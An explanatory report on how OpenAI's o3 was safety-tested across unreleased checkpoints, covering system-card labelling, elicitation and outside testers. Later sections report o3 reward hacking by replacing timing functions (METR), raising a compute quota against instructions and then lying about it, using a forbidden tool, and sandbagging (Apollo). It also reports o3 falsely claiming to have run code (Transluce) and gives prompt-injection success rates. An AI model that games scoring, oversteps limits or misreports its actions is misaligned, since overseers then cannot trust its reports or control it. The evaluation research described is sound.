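# Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3 on Pre-Release Checkpoints

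## How a model changes between training and release

OpenAI o3 is a large language model released on 16 April 2025. It belongs to the o-series, whose "reasoning" models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. On the day of the release, OpenAI (2025) published a system card, the safety report it issues with a model, covering o3 and the smaller o4-mini. In it, OpenAI reported that its Safety Advisory Group, the company leaders who review test results and make recommendations, had decided that o3 did not reach the "High" threshold in any of three categories of dangerous capability.

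That threshold comes from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards they require. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High in any of them needs safeguards before deployment.

The claim concerns the version of o3 released on 16 April, but some of the evidence for it comes from earlier versions that were never released. OpenAI tested intermediate versions throughout training, then ran a last round of automated tests on late versions that it called launch candidates. Some outside groups also tested earlier versions.

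Testing an earlier checkpoint is not necessarily a problem. If the last weeks of training changed only the tone of the answers, an earlier biology score is as good as a later one. But if they made the model better at using its tools, the earlier score may be too low, which is worrying when the score is used to claim that the model falls below a threshold.

### One name, many checkpoints

A language model's abilities are stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. Everything after that is post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests. Much of the o-series' post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a grader scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights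 to make higher-scoring attempts more likely.

A model's weights change at every step of training, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, during the process. Strictly speaking, each checkpoint is a separate model, and "o3" refers to a family of them.

The checkpoints in a family can also branch. A developer can train one copy of a checkpoint to browse the web, another to answer every request, however dangerous, and a third to be a pleasant chat product. An "earlier version" of a released model may therefore be its direct ancestor or the end of a side branch.

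OpenAI gave an unusually clear account of these changes for o3-mini, a smaller model released on 31 January 2025. In the system card, OpenAI (2025) named two checkpoints, a "near-final" one and the launched one, which had small post-training improvements on the same base model. Red teamers (people who try to provoke unsafe output) and the human participants in two persuasion studies used the near-final checkpoint. All the other tests used the launched one. OpenAI judged that the near-final results remained valid for the release, but readers who disagree can tell which results to discount.

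The human tests were the ones run on the older checkpoint because human testing takes time, and a lab that wants to fix the problems testers find has to give them an unfinished model. One of these tests, a public jailbreaking contest run with the company Gray Swan, opened on 4 January, almost four weeks before launch.

OpenAI uses "launch candidate" in the o3 system card for a late version put forward for release. It doesn't define the term or say outright that the candidate and the released model are identical, though the natural reading is that one candidate was released unchanged.

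### What can change before release

The most obvious change is to the weights. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how OpenAI researchers took the finished o1, the predecessor of o3, and resumed reinforcement learning from that checkpoint with an emphasis on hard programming problems. The model's rating on CodeForces, a programming contest website that rates competitors much as chess federations rate players, rose from 1673 to 1807, or from the 89th percentile of competitors to the 93rd. Applying o1's score to the further-trained model would have underrated it.

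Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, and it can hide an ability without removing it. To measure such abilities, OpenAI makes a helpful-only model, which is trained to respond even when the response is unsafe. One of OpenAI's biology tests consists of long-form questions on five stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI reported that the helpful-only o3 scored above 20% on every stage, while the launch candidates consistently refused all the operational planning steps. A tester with only the launch candidates would have learned very little about o3's knowledge of those steps.

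Refusal training also changes the weights, so it overlaps with the first kind of change. A helpful-only model is therefore not just the shipped model with refusals turned off. OpenAI used to call such models "pre-mitigation", and in the o3-mini card it explained that they go through different post-training from the launched models. A test on a helpful-only model is always a test of a different checkpoint from the one released, even if OpenAI runs it just before release. That difference is usually acceptable when the goal is to measure what a model can do.

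A model's performance can also change while its weights stay fixed, depending on how much computing time it gets for each answer. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, tested the released o3 at several settings of "reasoning effort". Its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the model solved 41% of one set of 100 puzzles at low effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort, o3 returned only 93 answers and ARC Prize marked the missing seven as wrong, so the true gap may be somewhat larger.

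Developers also adjust this setting after release. On 10 June 2025 OpenAI launched o3-pro, which spends longer on each answer. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, o3-pro uses the same underlying model as o3, and the company referred readers to the existing o3 card for safety details. Yet reviewers in OpenAI's own comparison preferred o3-pro to o3 in every category tested. In January 2026 OpenAI unintentionally lowered the "extended" thinking time of a later model, GPT-5.2, then restored it in early February, and the model's name stayed the same throughout.

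Finally, the model's tools and system prompt can change. The system prompt is the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Another of OpenAI's biology tests asks multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge that people mostly learn in the laboratory. OpenAI found that access to a web browser raised the o3 launch candidate's score by 7% but did not change o4-mini's. A browser can inflate a score if the answers are online, but OpenAI wrote these questions with Gryphon Scientific and never published them. Because the browser affected the two models differently, there is no standard amount to add when correcting an old score for a new tool.

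### Elicitation

Testers deliberately use the same methods to bring out a model's full ability. This is called elicitation, and it consists of prompting, tools, extra training and computing time. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on what o3 can do, because better elicitation might bring out more.

In the programming study, the further-trained o1 had a rating of 1807 when it simply answered. The rating rose to 2092 when the researchers had it produce many solutions and discarded any that failed the sample tests printed with the problem. A more elaborate method, which grouped the solutions by their behaviour and ranked the groups, raised it to 2214. Better selection among the unchanged model's answers therefore added 407 points, compared with 134 from the extra training.

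The same model scored 213 points in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, under the normal limit of 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold. Human contestants don't get that many tries, but an attacker who can check answers with little effort might.

If two versions of o3 get different scores, the weights may have little to do with the difference unless the testers used the same set-up for both. Even when OpenAI releases exactly the weights it tested, users may get better results from them than the testers did.

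### The known versions of o3

At least these versions of o3 are on record:

- 20 December 2024: OpenAI demonstrated a first o3. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, linked to its puzzle scores the same day. ARC Prize now calls this version o3-preview.
- February 2025: OpenAI launched deep research, a ChatGPT feature that runs on an early version of o3.
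- February 2025: OpenAI reported contest results from at least two o3 checkpoints in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*. The olympiad results come from a later version than the CodeForces results, with fresher training data.
- 3 April 2025, going by the label: o3-2025-04-03, a pre-release snapshot that figures in the outside testing by the research lab Transluce.
- 16 April 2025: OpenAI released o3 to the public.

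OpenAI has confirmed that the December and April versions of o3 are different models. On the day of the release, ARC Prize added a note to its original announcement, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, warning that the new o3 was not the one it had tested.

Deep research is the best-documented side branch. It went live on 2 February 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Unveils AI Research Tool After DeepSeek Disruption*. A user asks a question, and the system searches the web for tens of minutes and writes a report. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) described the model behind it as a version of the upcoming o3 optimized for web browsing and data analysis. In a talk at the OpenAI Forum, staff called the model "fine-tuned", which means given extra training on a narrower body of material.

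According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), OpenAI built new datasets of browsing tasks for this extra training and used reinforcement learning on them to teach the model to search, click, scroll, read files and run Python code. It also reused safety data from o1 and added new data specific to browsing. Deep research therefore differed from the early o3 it started from in its weights, safety training and tools.

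Safety training late in development can change a model's behaviour a great deal. OpenAI tested both a pre-mitigation version of o3 and the launched version, and their results differed widely on some measures. One test checked whether the model would obey instructions hidden in material it came across online. When the material included images, one such attack succeeded 18.5% of the time against the pre-mitigation version and 2.6% against the launched version. These rates come from 27 and 38 trials, so their exact values mean little, but the success rates of the other image attacks also fell, all to zero.

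Under the earlier edition of the Preparedness Framework, which graded four risk categories from Low to Critical, the Safety Advisory Group rated deep research Medium overall. In April, OpenAI repeated in the o3 card a warning from the deep research card that several biology tests showed its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. This is good evidence of where the o3 family was heading but a weak measurement of the released o3, since deep research split off at an earlier point and was then trained for a different job.

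### What the dates in the names mean

Developers use the released o3 through OpenAI's API, which lets other software use the model. OpenAI's developer reference page, *o3*, lists a single dated snapshot, o3-2025-04-16. A snapshot is a version that developers can lock in so that its behaviour stays the same.

The date in that name is the release date. Training must have ended earlier, because OpenAI needed the finished weights before it could release them. The date in o3-2025-04-03 may not be the end of training either. It could be the day OpenAI saved the weights or the day it prepared them for testers. The thirteen days between the two labels therefore do not measure training time, and different labels alone do not prove that the weights differ.

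The web copy of the o3 card that OpenAI now hosts is dated 1 March 2024, more than a year too early. OpenAI has also revised that copy, with new results for one coding test in July 2025 and a new section on chains of thought in April 2026. So the original file of 16 April 2025 is the better record of what the company had measured at launch.

Since the release, the snapshot name seems to have stayed tied to one set of weights. When OpenAI cut the price of o3 in June 2025, some users suspected a cheaper, degraded model. Ted Sanders, a research manager at the company, replied in a comment that Willison reproduced on his weblog. Sanders said that the weights were the same and that OpenAI would give a changed model a new API name, except for a ChatGPT model whose name ends in "latest". This is one employee's assurance, but OpenAI does have the incentive he described, because paying customers build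 products on these snapshots and would be annoyed by silent changes. The assurance covers the weights in the API but not the thinking time or the system prompt in ChatGPT.

Outsiders can use a fixed snapshot to repeat an old test on the released model, but OpenAI will remove its o3 snapshots from the API on 11 December 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page.

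## Which versions of o3 OpenAI tested

OpenAI described its own testing of o3 in one sentence of the system card. It wrote that it ran "scalable evaluations" on o3 and o4-mini during training and on "intermediate post-trained checkpoints", and then "a final automated eval sweep on the launch candidates".

A scalable evaluation is an automated test that requires few enough resources to repeat on many checkpoints. A post-trained checkpoint has already gone through some post-training.

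OpenAI tested a late version of o3 as well as earlier ones, so its staff could have compared the scores and noticed if an ability had jumped towards the end of training. Outsiders can't make this comparison, because the text of the card gives no scores for the intermediate checkpoints.

### What the sentence leaves open

OpenAI didn't list the tests in the sweep. The card covers eleven tests under the Preparedness Framework: four in biology, two in cybersecurity and five in software engineering and AI research. None of them requires people to work with the model, so OpenAI could have run all eleven automatically. Cost doesn't seem to have kept tests out of the late round either, since OpenAI reported a launch-candidate score for PaperBench, in which a model has to replicate 20 AI research papers from scratch. My best guess is that most or all of the eleven were in the sweep, but the card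 doesn't confirm it.

An automated sweep can't include studies with human participants, and the o3 card has none like those OpenAI ran for o3-mini. In those studies, 46 biology experts compared answers from OpenAI's models with answers from human experts, and seven experts had access to o3-mini for a week so OpenAI could see how much it helped them. Automated tests are easier to repeat on the final version of a model, but they are weaker evidence about what a person could achieve with its help.

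OpenAI also didn't say how far apart the versions were. It gave no dates for the checkpoints or the sweep, and didn't say how much training took place in between. An "intermediate" checkpoint could come from a week before the end of training or from two months before.

OpenAI may have had more than one o3 launch candidate, so the one it tested may not be the model that shipped. The plural "launch candidates" is weak evidence of several o3 candidates, since the sentence covers both o3 and o4-mini. When discussing scores, OpenAI refers to "the o3 launch candidate" in the singular, which suggests that the scores come from one version. But a passage on outside testers mentions "the final launch candidate models", and "final" suggests there were earlier ones. Still, OpenAI would have had little reason to swap the version it had just tested for another before release.

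Readers know least about the helpful-only o3 because OpenAI didn't say which checkpoint it started from. If that checkpoint was an early one, the model may lack abilities that o3 gained later. That gap would matter most for the biology questions that the launch candidate refused to answer.

### Scores by version

OpenAI used four biology tests, including the two mentioned earlier, the long-form questions and the multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge. The other two were a set of 350 multiple-choice virology questions from the biosecurity group SecureBio and an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, a set of 108 questions about correcting faulty laboratory procedures.

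For cybersecurity, OpenAI used more than 100 capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles where the goal is to find a hidden piece of text. It also built a "cyber range", in which the model must carry out a complete operation on a simulated network.

The tests for AI self-improvement are mostly programming tasks. The model answers interview questions for research engineers, fixes reported problems in real software (SWE-bench Verified), and reproduces code changes (pull requests) that OpenAI employees made. It also does freelance programming jobs with known prices (SWE-Lancer) and replicates research papers (PaperBench).

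The table shows which version of o3 OpenAI named in the card's text for each result. "Not named" refers only to the text, because the charts compare more variants than the text discusses.

| Test | Version named | Browsing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biology questions | Helpful-only | Not named | Above 20% on each of five stages |
| Long-form biology questions | Launch candidate | Not named | Refused all operational planning steps |
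| Virology questions | Not named | Not named | Above the human average of 40% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Helpful-only | On | Above the median expert (42%), below the expert consensus (54%) |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | All other o3 versions tested | Not named | Below the median expert (42%) |
| Practical ("tacit") knowledge | Launch candidate | On and off | 7% higher with browsing; above a strong expert (63%), not above the expert consensus (80%) |
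| Capture-the-flag | Not named | Off | 89% high-school, 68% collegiate, 59% professional (pass@12) |
| Cyber range, larger network | With refusals and helpful-only | On and off | Solved only with solver code |
| Cyber range, smaller network | Not named | Not named | Solved only with solver code |
| Research engineer interviews | Launch candidate | Not named | Near-perfect on the coding questions |
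| SWE-bench Verified | Helpful-only | Not named | 71% |
| OpenAI pull requests | Launch candidate | Off | 44% |
| SWE-Lancer, rescored | Helpful-only | On | 55% of coding tasks; $76,250 earned |
| SWE-Lancer, rescored | Launch candidate | Off | $86,100 earned |
| PaperBench | Launch candidate | Off | 18% |

The SWE-Lancer figures come from the web copy of the card, where OpenAI replaced the original results in July 2025 after fixing problems with the test.

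OpenAI never released the model that scored 71% on SWE-bench Verified. The launch candidate scored 44% on pull requests and 18% on PaperBench, so the three scores don't describe a single "o3" model. Using the highest score from any variant makes sense for a safety decision, but that score isn't necessarily the released model's.

For some tests, the missing checkpoint label hardly matters. Even GPT-4o, a much older model, beat the human average on the virology questions, so any o3 checkpoint would probably have done the same. The answers to the interview questions were nearly perfect, so a later checkpoint could not have improved on them much.

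The missing label matters more for the capture-the-flag results. OpenAI attributed those scores to "o3" without saying whether the tested version was the launch candidate or whether it had refusal training. It credited the improvement over earlier o-series models to better tool use and to making use of long attempts. Post-training can improve both, so an intermediate checkpoint might well score lower than the released model.

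OpenAI made 16 attempts at each challenge and recorded pass@12, the share of challenges that a model solves at least once in 12 attempts, "over the best set of rollouts" (a rollout is one attempt). If this means that OpenAI picked the 12 most favourable attempts, one success in 16 was enough for a challenge to count as solved. That would raise o3's score. In a test of dangerous abilities, a score that is too high is safer than one that is too low, but it can't make up for an unknown difference between checkpoints.

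The cyber range results depend less on the version tested. OpenAI gave the models no help, hints, or partial code for the solution, and on the larger network it made 30 attempts at each level of help. It tried o3 with and without browsing, and with and without refusals, and no variant succeeded without the partial code. When several variants of a model all fail, a slightly later one is less likely to succeed.

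Still, a model can score zero and come close to succeeding. Without any help, o4-mini reached every milestone that OpenAI tracked on the smaller network and failed only at the last step. A small improvement in a model that close could change the result.

On ProtocolQA, by contrast, how o3 compared with experts depended on which variant OpenAI tested. OpenAI gave the questions to 19 scientists with PhDs, whose median score was 42%. The helpful-only o3 with browsing was the one variant that beat that score. If OpenAI had tested just the launch candidate, o3 would have looked weaker than a typical expert. The higher score may partly reflect online material about the questions, though, since they come from a published set and OpenAI warned that online discussion of them could have affected the results.

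OpenAI turned off browsing for the capture-the-flag, pull request and PaperBench tests because solutions to the hacking challenges and information about the papers are available online, and because it didn't want its internal code to leak. The released o3 can search the web, so even if the weights are identical, these scores come from a model with fewer tools than the one people use.

The text also doesn't give the reasoning effort used for the Preparedness tests other than SWE-Lancer and PaperBench, for which OpenAI specified high effort. Two scores for the same checkpoint could differ because of reasoning effort alone.

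The sentence about checkpoints also covers only the Preparedness tests. OpenAI ran separate tests on refusals and jailbreaks, and labelled those results simply "o3". On OpenAI's harder set of requests for forbidden content, o3 avoided unsafe answers 92% of the time. The deep research results showed how much safety training can change a model's behaviour, so it would be useful to know whether o3 got this score before or after its last round of safety training.

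OpenAI did name the versions used in one of these tests. Outside red teamers used images to try to provoke unsafe answers from near-final checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini. They received several checkpoints of each model over time, and OpenAI grouped the results together, so readers can't tell whether the later checkpoints were safer than the earlier ones.

### The clearer labels for o3-mini

Two and a half months earlier, OpenAI had avoided most of these ambiguities in the o3-mini card. It named the two checkpoints and specified that "o3-mini" meant the launched one unless otherwise noted. It also gave many of the biology results a second label, "pre-mitigation" for the helpful-only model or "post-mitigation" for the one with safety training. It described the post-mitigation model as the final checkpoint as of 31 January 2025, the day of the release, and added that scores in production could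 still vary with the final parameters and the system prompt.

The o3 card has no such default. OpenAI did describe its testing more precisely for o3, specifying an automated sweep on the launch candidates, whereas for o3-mini it had mentioned only a final sweep before launch. But a score labeled only "o3" could still come from the launch candidate or an earlier version. A line like the one in the o3-mini card would have made clear which version the capture-the-flag scores refer to.

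OpenAI may have thought it had less to explain for o3 than for o3-mini. Part of the near-final testing of o3-mini was two human studies of persuasion, which the new version of the Preparedness Framework no longer tracked. That can't be the whole explanation, because the image red teaming of o3 did use near-final checkpoints. The o1 card had already drawn a complaint in December 2024 that it was unclear which version of o1 some results described.

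The o3-mini results also show why a reader can't just guess the missing labels. On the multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge, the pre-mitigation model scored 68%, above the 63% that OpenAI used as the mark of a strong expert, while the launched model did not beat that mark. On ProtocolQA, the launched model scored higher, with 23% against 18% for the pre-mitigation model, though the gap is only about five questions and could be luck. Still, a helpful-only score is not a reliable upper bound on the released model's score.

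In the rescored SWE-Lancer results for o3, which version looks more capable also depends on the measure. The helpful-only model with browsing had the highest accuracy on the coding tasks, but the launch candidate without browsing earned about $10,000 more. The tasks have different prices, so a model can solve fewer and still earn more.

### How outsiders graded the disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades AI companies on how much they disclose about their models. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) runs the index, and its December 2025 edition assessed OpenAI on o3. A company scores one point or none on each item.

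Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI a point for evaluating o3's risks before release and publishing the results at launch. The report cites the sentence about intermediate checkpoints and launch candidates as evidence. A company earns the point by publishing clear measurements for most of the risks it has named, which OpenAI had done. But none of the report's items on capability tests, risk tests or mitigations covers which version the company tested. OpenAI deserved the point for publishing results, but the point doesn't show whether those results describe the released model.

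The same assessment mixes up two versions of o3. An answer written in OpenAI's name gives the 71% on SWE-bench Verified as a headline result for "OpenAI o3", but the quotation beneath it attributes the score to the helpful-only model. Stanford CRFM awarded the point without commenting on the difference.

Another answer fills a small gap in the card by describing the biology and cyber range comparisons as being between "pre-mitigation checkpoints" and "post-mitigation launch-candidate models". If that is right, the cyber range version with refusals was the launch candidate. That makes the failure on the larger network better evidence about the released o3, because the version closest to release seems to have failed too.

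OpenAI scored zero on disclosing the stages of o3's development, how long its final training run lasted, and which models it derives from. Readers would need these details to judge how far an intermediate checkpoint was from the released model. OpenAI also scored zero on making its risk tests reproducible. The graders noted that its public testing code doesn't seem to cover the cyber range, so outsiders can't simply rerun that test on the released model.

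OpenAI did earn a point for how it labels versions for its customers. Its dated snapshot names identify each version exactly, and it could have used them in the system card. Writing "o3-2025-04-16" beside each score from the released weights would have removed most of the doubt.

### OpenAI's later cards

By 2026 OpenAI was more precise about thinking time. In the preview card for GPT-5.6, a later family of models, it showed how scores changed with reasoning effort instead of reporting a single number. It also planned to publish an updated card when the models became generally available, so that the preview card would not have to describe the later release too.

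In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explained that it ran capability tests at maximum reasoning effort and safety tests at the lowest settings it deployed. The o3 card included no such general rule. OpenAI also said that maximum effort gives "an upper bound of capabilities", which is too strong because better elicitation might still bring out more. Its description of the o3 results as a lower bound was more accurate.

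OpenAI's newest system card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It includes a change log and separates the biology tests into those for the High threshold, those for the more severe Critical threshold, and those that were only informational. This separation makes it easier to see which tests counted towards a decision, but readers also need to know which checkpoint produced each score.

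SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside account, is an example of a fuller record. It describes variants that shared the same underlying checkpoint but had different safeguards. One had its biological classifiers, which are separate filters that screen for dangerous content, switched off. Another, which OpenAI never released, had neither these filters nor the model's own biological safeguards. Others had all the safeguards planned for the public release.

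SecureBio also reported that it received access on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, and received updated launch-candidate configurations on 6 November. It submitted its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. So at least for this model, "launch candidate" referred to more than one configuration, and OpenAI was still changing the candidates eleven days before launch.

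During those weeks, SecureBio reported that an early variant with the classifiers switched off rarely refused a set of biology requests that the model should refuse. OpenAI then provided an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the early result did not apply to the model the public would get. Without the labels and dates, a reader could easily have thought it did.

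## Which versions of o3 outside testers received

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* contains two statements about outside testing that seem to conflict. OpenAI wrote that third-party assessors received early checkpoints "as well as the final launch candidate models". A few lines later, it wrote that METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, "evaluated earlier checkpoints of o4-mini and o3".

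Both statements can be true. The statement about access covers the assessors as a group, so perhaps only some of them received a launch candidate. Or METR may have received one too late to repeat its tests. But the public can learn about the released o3 only from the results assessors report, not from the fact that they had access.

OpenAI repeated the statement about access almost word for word in its answers to a survey about AI companies' safety practices, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). It also listed what each assessor had tested, but not which version of o3.

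The table shows where each group's results come from, as far as OpenAI or the testers have said.

| Tester | Subject | Version behind the results | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Long tasks done without human help | "Earlier checkpoints" | Summarized in the card |
| Apollo Research | Scheming and sabotage | Not named | Partly reported in the card |
| Pattern Labs | Hacking | Not named | Summarized in the card |
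| US AI Safety Institute | Hacking, biology | Not named | None in the card |
| UK AI Security Institute | Hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomy, safeguards | Not named | None in the card |
| Image red teamers | Unsafe answers to images | Several near-final checkpoints, pooled | Relative ranking in the card |
| Transluce | Truthfulness | o3-2025-04-03 | Published by Transluce |

### METR

METR's work on o3 and o4-mini took 15 days. During that time, OpenAI shared some of its internal test results and helped METR interpret the results of METR's own tests.

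METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a person. According to OpenAI's summary, o3 had a time horizon of about 1 hour 30 minutes and o4-mini about 1 hour 15 minutes. Both were higher than METR had projected from earlier models. METR had just updated its set of tasks, so these figures aren't directly comparable with its older ones.

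METR also caught o3 reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. This happened in roughly 1% of all attempts, but much more often on some tasks than on others. On a task to speed up code for graphics chips, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, though 24 runs are too few to give a precise rate. One method was to replace the functions that measured the running time, which made the code appear implausibly fast.

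METR counted successful hacks as failures, so the time horizon depends on how often a checkpoint cheats as well as on how capable it is. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how METR first got a time horizon of roughly 13 hours for GPT-5.4, a later model, then about 6 hours after discounting the hacks. The effect on o3 was probably smaller because it rarely cheated overall. Still, further reinforcement learning can make a model cheat more or less, so a later checkpoint of o3 could have a different time horizon even if it were no better at the tasks.

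A related worry is sandbagging, where a model deliberately hides what it can do. METR saw no sign of it in o3's outputs but warned that it might not be visible there. The obvious place to look is the model's chain of thought. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that METR and Apollo had used chains of thought in their tests since GPT-5, which was released after o3. This suggests that they tested o3 without them.

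METR did not think its results showed significant catastrophic risk from o3. It also argued that testing a model only once it is fully trained gives limited assurance, and that testing during development may be important too. A company's staff may use a model for months before the public does, and a test from that period is good evidence about the model they were using, though weaker evidence about the one that shipped.

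### Apollo Research

Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which it defines as covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of the developers or users. Neither OpenAI nor Apollo said which version of o3 Apollo tested. The o3 entry in Apollo's *Scheming research*, which lists its contributions to system cards, gives only the subject of the tests and the main finding. Apollo has often been more precise about other models. Its entry for GPT-5.4 mentions a "near-final checkpoint", and its entry for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 mentions an early snapshot.

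The amount of testing behind Apollo's o3 results varied widely. Apollo ran each scheming test at least 100 times per model. It usually gave the model a goal, strongly urged the model to pursue it, and watched whether the model deceived anyone along the way. Both o3 and o4-mini schemed less than o1, but o3 sometimes gave deliberately poor answers on a test even when Apollo had given it no goal. Apollo also tested for strategic deception but kept the detailed results private.

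Some of the deception looked like ordinary office misconduct. In one scenario, Apollo gave a model 100 credits of computing time, too few for an urgent job, and told it not to change the quota. The model raised the quota to 500, then told a system administrator that it had stayed within the original limit. In another, o3 received administrator rights in exchange for promising not to use a certain tool, then used the tool anyway.

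For sabotage, Apollo explicitly told the model to damage another AI model, for example by training a hidden weakness into it. This measures whether a model could do this, not whether it would choose to. Apollo ran three long tests, each at three levels of difficulty, and reported the best score from up to five attempts. On average, o3 scored 0.58, compared with 0.17 for o4-mini and 0.05 for o3-mini.

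"Operational constraints" sometimes limited Apollo to a single attempt, and it got no o3 result for certain tests. More attempts cannot lower a best score, so o3's 0.58 may well be too low. Apollo's results would have been incomplete even if it had tested the exact model that shipped.

The one good comparison of how much the version matters in tests of this kind involves Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Apollo Research tested an early checkpoint and advised Anthropic not to deploy it. With Anthropic's permission, Apollo then ran the same scheming tests on the released version and published both sets of results in *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025). The released version schemed about half as often as the early one when Apollo gave the model no goal, or gave it a goal without urging it on. There was no significant difference when Apollo told the model that nothing mattered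 besides its goal.

Opus 4 is one model from another company, so it would be a mistake to apply its numbers to o3. But the comparison between its two versions suggests which of Apollo's o3 results depend most on the version tested. Most of the scheming tests in the card used strong urging, and the two versions of Opus 4 behaved alike in that setting. The poor answers that o3 gave when given no goal are more likely to have changed before release.

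Apollo tested o3 again for the same study, which covered models already released, but didn't compare the results with those from a pre-release o3. In July 2026, Apollo argued for broader outside assessments that cover a whole training run.

### Pattern Labs

Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, tested o3 on 36 hacking challenges. The model solved 16 of the 19 easy ones, 7 of the 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones.

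The challenges tested three skills. On average, o3 succeeded 51% of the time at evading detection, 29% at attacking simulated networks, and 29% at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. The smaller o4-mini also solved 23 challenges. It did worse than o3 on the easy ones and better on the medium ones, so a few challenges either way can change which model looks stronger.

Irregular reported that when the models had a target's source code, they occasionally compiled it to make a private copy that was easier to attack. At other times they found information that was key to getting further into a system, then ignored it. Irregular concluded that neither model posed a significant risk as a tool for attackers. OpenAI summarized this slightly differently, writing that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

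Neither account names a checkpoint or gives dates. The omission matters because more training on long tasks might fix a weakness such as forgetting a useful discovery. If the four failures on hard challenges came from losing track of the work rather than from lacking the necessary skills, they are less reassuring about a later version than about the one tested.

It is also unclear whether the model Pattern Labs tested would refuse some requests, which matters because a refusal in a hacking test can look like a lack of ability. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some outside testers had received helpful-only models, but did not say which ones.

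The testers' budgets are also unknown. OpenAI let outside testers send more queries than ordinary customers could, but still capped the number. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget in one of its own hacking tests from 10 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. A tight enough budget could therefore have produced too low a score even in a test of the final o3.

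### The US and UK government institutes

OpenAI was clearest about the versions it offered to the two government institutes, but the card has no results from either. OpenAI mentioned the early checkpoints and the launch candidates, then wrote that it had given the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute early access to "these versions". The US institute tested hacking and biology, and the UK institute tested hacking, chemistry and biology, and autonomy.

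The UK institute also received "an early version of the safeguards". Its findings on those safeguards may not apply to the ones that protected the released o3.

The two institutes had published more about o1. Four months before the o3 release, NIST (2024), the US standards agency that housed the American institute, published their joint technical report on o1, which included results for individual hacking tasks and the number of messages the model needed to solve them. According to NIST's accompanying overview, the institutes tested o1 for a limited period before its release and shared their findings with OpenAI.

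The institutes may have told OpenAI what they found for o3 too, but this is a guess that outsiders can't check. If they did, the Safety Advisory Group could have had better evidence about the launch candidate than the public has.

The UK institute seems to have published few reports on individual models. An undated profile in Raconteur, a business publication, mentioned performance tests of only two, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute later published a broader study, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, on models released between 2022 and October 2025. A study of trends can't replace a report that ties results to a particular checkpoint of o3.

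The US institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), worked differently on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI reported that CAISI used early access to prepare by learning how the system was built, then looked for weaknesses in the released system, so its findings came from the product people use.

### The image red teamers

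The outside red teamers who tested o3 with images worked on near-final checkpoints. They saw answers from GPT-4o, o1, o3 and o4-mini side by side, without the models' names. They were asked to have conversations involving images in which at least one model gave an answer they considered unsafe, then pick the least safe answer. OpenAI turned their choices into Elo scores, the kind of rating used in chess, with higher scores for models that seemed safer.

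The red teamers generally judged o3 and o4-mini to be safer than o1, and all three to be safer than GPT-4o. The test design is sensible for comparing models because each model gets the same adversarial prompt and the judges don't know which model is which. But the results show only which model seemed safer, not how often any of them gave an unsafe answer.

OpenAI pooled several checkpoints of o3, so the combined score could also make the last checkpoint look worse than it was, or hide a late decline in safety. OpenAI could probably have reported a score for each checkpoint, since running the comparison must have required knowing which version produced each answer.

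### Transluce

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is the only outside tester that named its exact snapshot, o3-2025-04-03. It published its findings on the day of the release. OpenAI didn't list Transluce among the assessors in the card. Transluce may have got access through a separate programme, announced in December 2024, in which safety researchers could apply to study OpenAI's next models. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* said the programme would add to the company's formal testing, not replace it, and gave 10 January 2025 as the closing date.

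Transluce found that o3 often claimed to have taken actions it hadn't taken, particularly running code, which it had no tool to do. In one conversation, a user asked for a random prime number, and the model gave a number that wasn't prime and said it had checked it with a program. When the user pointed out the error, the model blamed a copying mistake instead of admitting that there had been no program. In another conversation, it claimed to have done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT.

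The researchers first noticed this while chatting with the model. They then used other AI models to hold many more conversations with o3 and search the transcripts for similar claims. They also tested older models the same way and found that o-series models falsely claimed to have used a code tool more often than OpenAI's GPT models did.

Transluce suggested several explanations. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers does little to encourage honesty about how the model reached them. A model that had tools during much of its training may also behave as though it still has them. In addition, o3 has no access to its chain of thought from earlier turns of a conversation, so it may have to make something up when a user asks how it got an answer.

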